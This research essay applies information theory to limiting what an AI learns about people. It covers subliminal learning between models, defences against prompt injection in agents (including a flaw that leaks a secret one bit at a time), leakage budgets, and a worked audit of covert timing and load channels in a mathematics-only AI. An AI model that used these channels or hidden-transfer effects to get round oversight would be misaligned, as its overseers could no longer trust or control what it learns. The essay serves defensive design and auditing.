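Roughly one person in 1,500 lives in Melbourne, so inferring that someone lives there supplies between 10 and 11 of the 33 bits needed to identify them. A filter that looks for names and addresses would count zero bits, while counting eight bits per character would give several hundred for even a short comment. The true figure is somewhere in between, and the auditor can't find it from the text alone because it also depends on who is reading.

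### What the receiver already knows

Let X be a fact about a person, Y the input, and K what the receiver already knows. The amount the receiver learns about X from Y is I(X;Y | K), the mutual information between X and Y given K, which can be larger than I(X;Y). Suppose X and K are independent coin flips, and Y is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Y reveals nothing about X on its own, but a receiver that already knows K can use Y to determine X exactly.

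The hook turn example works partly like this, because a reader who doesn't know where drivers make such turns learns much less from the comment. An AI with little knowledge of people should therefore learn less from the same queries, which is a reason to keep that knowledge out from the start. But if the AI keeps its old queries and later acquires the missing knowledge, it can interpret them then.

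Whatever K is, the receiver can't learn more bits than Y contains. Counting all the bits of an input therefore gives a safe upper limit, even for a receiver that knows a great deal. Any lower estimate depends on an assumption about what the AI knows, and someone would have to test that assumption.

Prior knowledge also lets a model combine facts that look harmless separately. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on the distances between known cities and a city that appeared only under a code name. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer further questions. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with more complex facts.

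The distance to an undisclosed city, given to the nearest kilometre, can carry about 14 bits, and ten bits are enough to pick one city out of 1,000. A filter that approves each distance separately would miss what several distances reveal together. An auditor with a leakage budget would add up the bits from all the distances, but a budget small enough to protect the city's identity would hardly allow a single exact distance.

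### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a preference from seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded replies that were not correctly formatted numbers and trained another copy, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. They then asked the student to name its favourite animal. For comparison, they trained a second student on numbers from a teacher without that instruction.

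The effect appeared, but unevenly. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, students named some animals, such as the panda and the eagle, more often after training on numbers from a teacher that loved them, but named the elephant, dog and tiger less often. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly. The student of a Trump-loving teacher mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its replies, compared with about 0.06% for the comparison student. Lists of chess moves also passed on preferences, though less well than numbers did. A third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

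Van der Weijden and colleagues found that the preference passed on more strongly when the teacher had fewer numbers to choose from, the opposite of what they expected. They compared numbers of up to three digits with two-digit and one-digit numbers. Each reply contained up to ten numbers, so going from three digits to one cut the maximum capacity of the 10,000 replies by two thirds, from about a million bits to 332,000. The researchers suggest that a smaller range concentrates the signal.

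These results are consistent with the ceiling. Choosing one of ten animals takes only 3.3 bits, and the student had already learned what the animals were. The data had 100,000 to 300,000 times the capacity needed to convey the choice. A limit on bits would have to be extremely low to rule out this kind of transfer, and above that limit, capacity is a poor predictor of the effect's strength.

Looking for the signal directly is also hard. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to a small set of positions in the data where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens (words, parts of words or numbers). Leaving those positions out of training mostly removed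 the effect. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the order of the numbers may matter less than this suggests. When they drew numbers at random with the same frequencies as the teacher's, 40 to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia, a family of small open models, but only 5 to 36% remained in OLMo, another family.

### Whether the models must be related

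Cloud and colleagues found that a preference passed from teacher to student only if both came from the same base model, the general model that developers later adapt. Camila Blank and colleagues got a similar result in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). When they trained a Qwen student on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for dogs, the student named dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training. They also found no transfer from a Qwen teacher to an OLMo student.

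Tang and colleagues varied the relationship between teacher and student more systematically. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every comparison student did, and measured how much higher each student's probability was than its matched comparison student's.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among them (percentage points) | Largest increase |
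|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it was usually much weaker between different models. In Pythia, the strongest of these cases often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had deteriorated.

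How the student learns and how people use it also matter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, mostly trained students with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect first grew and then shrank as they enlarged the added set, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with all the weights trained in a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. Nief and colleagues also found that one student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when the test began with the same standing instruction as its training, but only 12.9% with no instruction, even though it had received the same bits in both cases.

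Subliminal learning can pass on abilities too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words and had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. They removed anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on the answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, while the teacher scored 95.2%.

They also tried to teach the student to predict the output of a small, randomly generated neural network, an ability it did not already have in a weaker form. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about their values. It learned part of the task only when they also showed it the probabilities that the teacher had given to its 32 most likely tokens at each point. The text almost certainly had enough capacity, since it included 250,000 lists of words and the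 network had only 420 parameters. The result suggests that unrelated data can more easily strengthen something a receiver already has than teach it something new.

Cleaning the data gives uncertain protection. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which preferences survived paraphrases that kept the meaning of the text. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that prevented the transfer without making the student worse at its task. The same paper found subliminal learning in all eight new kinds of task it tested.

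For a domain-restricted AI, the danger probably lies less in people's queries than in training material from other models, since people are not copies of the AI's base model. But the AI's developers might well use a general-purpose model to write practice problems, and that model has learned a great deal about people. Training the restricted AI from scratch would make transfer less likely, though Tang and colleagues' results suggest it could still happen. Their experiments with Pythia at different stages of training are more encouraging. When students learned from a teacher's probabilities, a student only 2,000 steps into its original training acquired almost none of the teacher's preference, even from teachers that passed it on to students further into training.

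### Typed inputs for agents

Engineers have already built systems that restrict a model's inputs to a few possible values to stop prompt injection, in which an AI follows instructions in text it should only read, such as an email. This problem affects agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act on the results. Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent into two models. A privileged model plans and acts without ever reading untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that can't act.

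*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that lets a little information from untrusted text reach an AI agent's planner. FIDES labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, much as an Orange Book system labels files, and stores untrusted text where the planner can refer to it without reading it. The planner can ask a quarantined model a question about the text and specify the form of the reply. FIDES ranks these forms by how much information they can carry, from least to most: a yes or no, a choice from a list, and free text. The system's owner may let the planner act on a yes or no, on the ground that the untrusted text can then influence it by at most one bit.

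With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests. With OpenAI's o1 model, it also completed 16% more tasks than a simple agent under the same kind of policies. However, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that FIDES's tests did not use the rule that admits short replies. The results therefore don't show how well that rule works.

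Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) relied on restricted replies in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their quarantined model may send only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. No prompt injection succeeded against the agents they built for shopping, scheduling and fixing software. They chose these types because none can express an instruction, not to limit the number of bits, but the number each type could carry is easy to work out.

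| Input to the privileged side | Possible values | Most it can carry (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Which of three repair plans is best | 3 | 1.6 |
| A one-hour meeting slot in a week of nine-hour days | 63 | 6.0 |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 for a product review | 121 | 6.9 |
| A number stored in 64 bits | 2^64 | 64 |

The last type could identify any living person, so a type that is safe against instructions isn't necessarily safe here. A whole number with no upper limit could even encode a book. The subject of the data matters as well as its size. One of the review scores measures how strongly a customer supports a product, which is the sort of thing a domain-restricted AI should not learn. The quarantined model also has to understand people to do its job, so this design moves knowledge of people to another model instead of removing the need for it.

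Small replies add up if the agent can query repeatedly. Garby and colleagues describe such a flaw in CaMeL, a related system. Each time CaMeL runs a piece of generated code, an observer can learn whether the security policy blocked it, which is one bit. Ordinary code outside the monitored part can rerun the generated code without limit, so an attacker can extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

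Garby and colleagues propose accepting an untrusted value only if it is on a list of n values that the programmer has fixed in advance. This should let through at most log₂ n bits per use, though they leave a formal proof to future work. The list has to be fixed because an attacker who could influence it would gain another channel. In their banking agent, account numbers and payment amounts don't fit on a short list, so for these they suggest an explicit bit budget, with the user deciding whether to trust the source.

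Costa and colleagues' guarantee also does not cover old side effects such as timing, or what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. If a planner could distinguish 1,000 different delays before a yes-or-no reply, the delay could carry about ten bits in addition to the one bit in the reply. Releasing every reply after the same fixed time would close that channel, just as seL4 closes a timing channel by making switches between security domains take a fixed time.

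### Budgets for what a model learns

Some researchers have proposed limits, measured in bits, on what a model takes in, but mainly to keep out instructions. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a leakage budget for private information. In its system, a user wants a large cloud model to help with a document that should stay on the user's own computer. A small local model reads the document, the cloud model sees only what the user approves, and the two write an answer together. The cloud model has to see the answer so far to continue it, so the answer itself can leak private information.

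A program on the user's computer keeps a running account of this leakage. For each token, let p(x) be the probability of token x according to the cloud model's suggestions, and m(x) its probability once the document has had its influence. The charge is

the sum over x of m(x) · ln(m(x) / p(x)).

If the document raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 90%, and "no" is the only alternative, it uses 0.37 nats of the budget (a nat is about 1.44 bits). When the budget runs out, the document stops influencing the answer.

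Yuan and colleagues tested this on 300 school mathematics problems, with all the numbers hidden from the cloud model.

| Arrangement | Correct answers | Average charge (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone, numbers hidden | 2% | 0 |
| Small local model alone | 41% | 0 |
| Both, with a budget of 16 nats | 2% | 16 |
| Both, with no limit | 83% | 72 |
| Cloud model writes a program, local computer runs it | 69% | 0 |
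| Cloud model sees everything | 92% | Not measured |

A budget of 16 nats destroyed the benefit, but redesigning the task preserved much of it without revealing any numbers. The cloud model wrote a program with placeholders, and the user's computer filled in the real values. For a domain-restricted AI, restating a problem to require less information about people may also be better than rationing that information.

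The experiments also revealed a leak that a check of the answers would have missed. In one existing method, the local model drafts a few tokens and the cloud model accepts or rejects them. Yuan and colleagues hid a six-digit code in the local documents. In 5 of 48 sessions in which the code was requested, the whole code reached the cloud in rejected drafts, though it never appeared in an answer. Their own system prevents this by sending the cloud model only the answer generated so far, but it does not protect against leaks through timing.

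Their budget limits average leakage, so it protects short secrets less than its size suggests. A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats. With a budget of 4 nats, the cloud model could still have up to a 34% chance of guessing the code, because the system might reveal all of it about a third of the time and nothing otherwise. Keeping that chance below one in a thousand would require a budget of about 0.006 nat.

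The same arithmetic applies to identifying a person. An average budget of about 10 bits could let an AI identify one of 2^33 equally likely people a third of the time. If the AI's input must instead be one of 1,024 possible messages, which is also 10 bits, its chance of identifying the right person is at most one in 8.4 million. A fixed list of possible inputs therefore gives a much stronger guarantee than an average budget of the same size.

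Researchers also measure leakage in other ways. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a system's outputs. Min-entropy leakage measures how much an observation improves the chance of guessing a secret on the first try.

*MNC* (2026) applies cumulative budgets to messages between AI agents. Loosening the budget to 1 on the paper's scale raised the task success rate from 42% to 57%, but it also raised leakage to the most successful attacker from 1.2% to 4.8%. Doubling the budget from there increased leakage further without improving the success rate.

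Yuan and colleagues note that budgets add up over successive answers, so they recommend keeping one account for each document. A domain-restricted AI that remembered its inputs would need a single account for all its users. At 16 nats per query, a thousand queries would allow about 23,000 bits a day, enough to identify about 700 people.

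## A worked audit of an AI confined to mathematics

An invented system can show how the five tasks fit together. All the figures are assumptions, chosen mainly to keep the arithmetic simple.

A research institute runs an AI that proves theorems. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives theorem proving as an example of a complex task that doesn't depend on people. A user picks one of 1,024 problems from a list that a program wrote in advance. The AI writes four proofs, a proof checker confirms that they are correct, and the user chooses the one they like best. Users often ask for the same problem again because the AI keeps finding shorter proofs.

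The AI handles 200 jobs a day. It can see the second each job arrives, and it finds out which proof the user chose. It keeps what it learns because the institute trains it every night on the day's jobs. A separate program, the gateway, passes jobs to the AI and proofs to the users. The gateway, the proof checker and the hardware make up the trusted computing base (TCB). The audit treats people as High and the AI as Low. The institute wants the AI to learn mathematics and nothing about people, so the audit counts every bit that depends on what a person did.

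### Drawing the matrix

The analyst lists everything users can do and everything the AI can detect, then marks which variables each operation modifies (M) or reads (R).

| Operation | Who | Problem | Arrival time | Chosen proof | Retry count | Error message | Machine load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a job | User | M | M | | | | M |
| Choose a proof | User | | | M | | | |
| Retry a job | User | | M | | M | | M |
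| Cancel a job | User | | | | | M | M |
| Read the next job | AI | R | R | | R | | |
| Read the outcome of a job | AI | | | R | | R | |
| Time its own work | AI | | | | | | R |

The R under machine load marks an indirect read. The AI is not told the load, but its work takes longer when the gateway is busy on the same processor.

Every column contains both an M for users and an R for the AI, so all six could carry information about people. The analyst has to count even the columns for the problem and the chosen proof, which the institute intends the AI to receive, because permitted messages can still carry information about people. The rule in Gligor's guide that a legal channel makes a column harmless would let the analyst ignore those two.

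The three columns on the right are side effects that a designer could easily overlook:

- If a user can retry a job up to three times, the retry count can carry 2 bits per job, or 400 bits a day.
- If the AI can receive any of eight error messages, they can carry 3 bits per job, or 600 bits a day.
- If the AI can tell each second whether the gateway is busy, the load can carry 86,400 bits a day.

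The last figure is about 15 times the total for the three columns on the left. The institute therefore removes all three side effects before going further. The gateway counts each retry as a new job against the day's limit of 200. It does not pass on error messages, and it lets the AI finish cancelled jobs, which wastes some work. The institute also gives the AI its own computer, so that users' activity no longer slows it down.

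### Adding up the ceiling

| Path | Possible values per job | Bits per job | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 1,024 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Arrival time | 86,400 | 16.4 | 3,280 |
| Chosen proof | 4 | 2 | 400 |
| Total | | 28.4 | 5,680 |

More than half the total comes from arrival times. Zhang, Askarov and Myers note in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that the time of an event can in principle encode an unlimited amount of information. Here, the AI's one-second clock limits each arrival to 16.4 bits. With a millisecond clock, each could carry 26.4 bits.

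The total is somewhat too high because it treats the jobs as numbered, whereas the AI sees 200 unnumbered jobs and could not tell if two had swapped places. There are 200! ways to number the jobs, so the total is too high by log₂ 200!, or about 1,245 bits. An evaluator can still use the simpler total, since an overestimate is safe.

The three paths together carry at most 5,680 bits a day, or 0.066 bit per second. This is below 0.1 bit per second, the rate above which the Orange Book's guideline recommends auditing a channel. Over a year, however, it adds up to about 2.1 million bits, enough to identify some 63,000 people at 33 bits each. This total is an upper limit and does not measure how much the AI would learn from users who were not trying to signal.

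The institute can't count on the AI lacking the capacity to store this information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts). At that rate, fewer than 600,000 parameters could store a full year's information at the ceiling, and a model with a billion parameters could store about 1,700 times as much.

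Limiting training to a small "adapter", a set of added weights, would cap what the AI keeps. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found that adapters store about 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter. One with 1.15 million parameters held 2.3 million bits, slightly more than the year's ceiling. But the paper describes these figures as lower bounds, since better training might store more, so an evaluator can't use them as a cap. The size of the adapter's file is a firm cap. The smallest adapter in the paper had 12,288 parameters, which at 16 bits each can hold at most about 197,000 bits. An adapter that small would also leave the AI very little room to learn mathematics.

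### Controls and their costs

The institute tries three controls, each on top of the ones before it.

| Control | Ceiling (bits per day) | Ceiling (bits per year) | Main cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,680 | 2.1 million | None |
| Nightly batch of 200 jobs | 2,400 | 876,000 | Answers take up to a day longer |
| Sort the batch | 1,180 | 431,000 | Urgent jobs can't go first |
| Withhold users' choices | 780 | 285,000 | The AI can't adapt to their taste |

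The nightly batch borrows from a design for anonymous email. Chaum (1981), in *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms*, proposed a computer called a mix, which hides who is writing to whom. It collects messages, makes them all the same size and sends them on in a sorted batch, so an observer can't match incoming messages to outgoing ones. The gateway likewise holds the day's jobs and passes them to the AI at two o'clock each morning, so the AI can't tell when during the day each job arrived.

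The batch size must be fixed. If it could be anything from 0 to 200, the size alone would carry up to 7.7 bits a night. On quiet days the gateway adds dummy jobs, chosen at random from the list, and on busy days it holds some jobs over. If users submit only 120 jobs, 40% of the AI's jobs that night are dummies. Chaum also used dummy messages, to hide how many real ones each person sent, and acknowledged that they might be too great a burden for some participants. *cMix Anonymization by High Performance Scalable Mixing* (2022) mentions another option, in which the mix sends a batch at set intervals if enough messages are waiting. The institute would then need fewer dummies, but the AI could learn one bit a night from whether the batch came.

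The main drawback of the batch for users is the wait. A job submitted at a random moment waits twelve hours on average before the AI starts on it. Someone who wants to try a different problem after seeing a proof gets only one attempt a day. The mitigator that Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) proposed in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* would be less drastic, but it would let some timing information through.

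At this stage the jobs are still in the order in which users submitted them, and each of the 200 places can carry 10 bits. If the gateway sorts the batch by problem number, the AI learns only how many times each problem appears. The number of possible batches is the number of ways to choose 200 problems from 1,024 with repeats allowed, so the ceiling falls from 2,000 bits to

log₂ C(1,024 + 200 − 1, 200) ≈ 780 bits.

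Sorting has little effect on users. The gateway has to keep a private record of who asked for what so that it can return the proofs. It could also send each problem only once a night, let everyone who asked for it share the proofs, and use the spare places for other problems. That would lower the ceiling slightly further, to about 725 bits.

Withholding users' choices removes only 400 bits a day, 7% of the original total, but it may be the most valuable of the three controls. *Language Models Model Us* argues that an AI would need a model of its listeners to keep up a deception for long, and users' choices would help it build one. Without them, the AI can't learn which proofs its users find clear, but the institute can still reward it for short proofs, because a program can measure a proof's length.

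Withholding users' choices from the AI also keeps the sorting effective. If the gateway sorted the jobs but later reported the choices in the order the jobs arrived, the AI could recover that order, which can carry up to 1,245 bits. An audit that counted each choice as two bits would miss these bits.

### What a text box would add

Users then ask for a text box where they can suggest how to approach a problem. The box holds 500 characters of 8 bits each, so 200 jobs a day could carry 800,000 bits, about a thousand times the 780 bits that remain. Ordinary English is predictable and carries perhaps one or two bits per character, but even at one bit, the text would carry 100,000 bits a day. The ceiling also has to allow for users who type something other than ordinary English.

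The text box would also undo the other controls, because a user could type in the time, which job is urgent, or which of yesterday's proofs was best. Even a purely mathematical suggestion may show who wrote it. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an AI agent that identified who wrote news articles with high accuracy by combining measurements of writing style with a language model's reasoning. The paper also used the agent's reasoning to guide rewrites that made writers harder to identify while preserving the meaning. The gateway could rewrite suggestions in this way, but the rewritten text could still carry thousands of bits, so an evaluator would have no upper limit to sign off on. A menu of 16 suggestions would carry at most 4 bits per job, or 800 bits a day.

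Users could also correct the proofs, and the AI could be trained on their corrections. How much information it absorbed from them would then depend on the training method. Tan and colleagues hid random two-digit codes among the answers in a set of training examples and compared two methods. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the example answers, the model stored 92% of the codes' information. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for good answers of its own, it stored none, because it rarely guessed a code and so was rarely rewarded for one.

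Rewards are not a complete protection, though. On an arithmetic task where the model already gave the right answer most of the time, it stored about 57 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples under GRPO, compared with about 193 under supervised fine-tuning. The result also has little bearing on the text box, because GRPO never showed the model the hidden codes, whereas the AI would read a user's suggestion directly. The institute decides against both the text box and the corrections.

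### Setting the budget

The system now meets a yearly budget of 300,000 bits, but a budget set at that figure would not correspond to any harm. The two harms the institute wants to prevent are the AI learning what persuades a particular user and the AI identifying a living person.

No useful budget protects against the first harm, because it takes only two bits to specify which of four styles of proof a user finds most convincing. The institute therefore relies on withholding users' choices entirely.

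For the second harm, the institute decides that the AI's chance of picking out the right person must stay below one in a million, even if someone deliberately signals to it. There are about 2^33 living people. If the AI can receive any of 2^b possible inputs over the year, its chance is at most 2^b / 2^33. With b = 13, this is one in 2^20, or about one in 1.05 million, so the budget is 13 bits. In terms of Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion, the institute tolerates 13 bits in a year and assumes that they all arrive correctly.

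This calculation assumes that the AI doesn't start with a shorter list of candidates, such as the members of one department.

The 13-bit budget covers only one year, so the institute deletes the trained AI every January and starts again from the original copy. It doesn't train the new copy on the old one's proofs, because they might pass on some of what the old copy had learned. Each restart therefore loses a year's practice in mathematics. To keep that practice, the institute would have to make the 13 bits last for as long as it uses the AI.

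The sorted batch can carry 780 bits a night, 60 times the budget for the year, so the institute instead has the AI work through the list in a fixed order, 200 problems a night, regardless of what users request. The full list takes just over five nights. Users look up the latest proofs and wait if they want better ones. Their requests no longer reach the AI, so the ceiling is zero bits.

With no influence from people, however, the AI would spend as much time on problems that nobody needs as on important ones. The institute uses most of its bit budget to correct this. On the first day of each month, the operators choose which half of the list the AI will work on, which adds up to 12 bits a year. The AI returns to each problem in the chosen half every two or three nights, while users interested in the other half have to wait until the operators switch. The day of the choice has to be fixed because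 letting the operators pick any of 30 days would add almost 5 bits each time.

*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* objects more generally to designs that rely on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from an increasingly capable system, though it accepts that moderate leakage might be fine. A budget that counts every possible input partly answers this objection because the limit holds however capable the AI is, but a more capable AI might make better use of each bit.

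### Logging and testing

The fixed order makes the system much easier to audit. Anyone who has the list and the operators' twelve choices can work out which jobs the AI should have received each night, and any difference from the log is a possible leak. In the earlier designs, an auditor could not tell a signal from an ordinary request.

The gateway keeps its log on a computer that the AI can't reach. It records:

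- the problems it sent each night and the exact time it sent them
- each choice the operators made, with their names
- every restart, software update or other file that entered the AI's computer
- the running total of bits used, so that it can refuse any choice that would exceed 13

The log also contains information about people, so the institute must never use it as training data.

To look for paths missing from the matrix, an evaluator can adapt the method that Tan and colleagues used with their hidden codes. The evaluator gives a test user a random eight-digit number and asks the user to send it to a spare copy of the AI by any means available, such as submitting many requests at once or cancelling them. The spare copy gets practice examples that pair such behaviour with known numbers, so that it can learn the code. The evaluator then checks what probability p the copy gives to the right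 number. The information that got through is

log₂ 100,000,000 − log₂ (1/p) bits.

If p is one in a thousand, 26.6 − 10 = 16.6 bits got through. The evaluator repeats this with many numbers, because the copy might guess one by luck. A result of zero may mean only that the user chose a poor way to signal. The evaluator deletes the copy afterwards, because the copy has been trained to read signals from people.

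After any change to the hardware or software, auditors need to measure again how much the time of the nightly delivery varies and whether the AI's speed changes when users are active.

### A finding that an evaluator could sign

> From 1 January to 31 December, people can convey at most 12 bits to the AI through the inputs listed in the attached matrix. The owner's budget is 13 bits. This finding does not cover what the AI knew at the start of the year or what the list of problems reveals about its designers. It depends on these assumptions:
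>
> 1. The matrix lists every way in which people can affect something that the AI can detect.
> 2. The gateway sends 200 jobs a night in the fixed order, at a time that doesn't depend on users' activity.
> 3. The operators choose between the two halves of the list on the first day of each month and make no other choices that affect the AI.
> 4. No text, retry, error message or choice of proof reaches the AI.
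> 5. The AI runs on the hardware and software described in the attached record and shares neither with users.
> 6. At the end of the year, the owner deletes the trained AI and all its proofs before starting a new copy.

Excluding the problem list matters because the program that generated it reflects its programmers' choices, and the AI receives all 1,024 problems. If the institute counted the list's whole text, the first few characters alone would exceed 13 bits.

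The assumption most likely to fail is that the matrix is complete. Suppose a nightly backup of users' files runs late after a busy day and briefly slows the network connection to the AI's computer. If the AI can detect the delay, it learns up to one bit a night, or 365 bits a year, 28 times the budget. The gateway's log would not show this, because the jobs themselves would be as expected.

New hardware can invalidate the finding even if it adds no column to the matrix. Suppose the clock on the AI's old computer showed only whole seconds, and the gateway always delivered the nightly batch within the same second. The new computer's clock shows milliseconds, and the delivery time varies over a range of 200 milliseconds depending on how many requests the gateway handled that day. Each delivery can now carry up to 7.6 bits, so two nights can exceed the year's budget.

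An evaluator can also go wrong by checking each channel separately, as the Orange Book's thresholds encouraged developers to do. Suppose the operators may shut the AI down for maintenance on one night of their choice each year. That choice can carry 8.5 bits and the monthly choices can carry 12, each within the budget of 13. Together they can carry 20.5 bits, enough to raise the AI's chance of identifying the right person to about one in 5,700.
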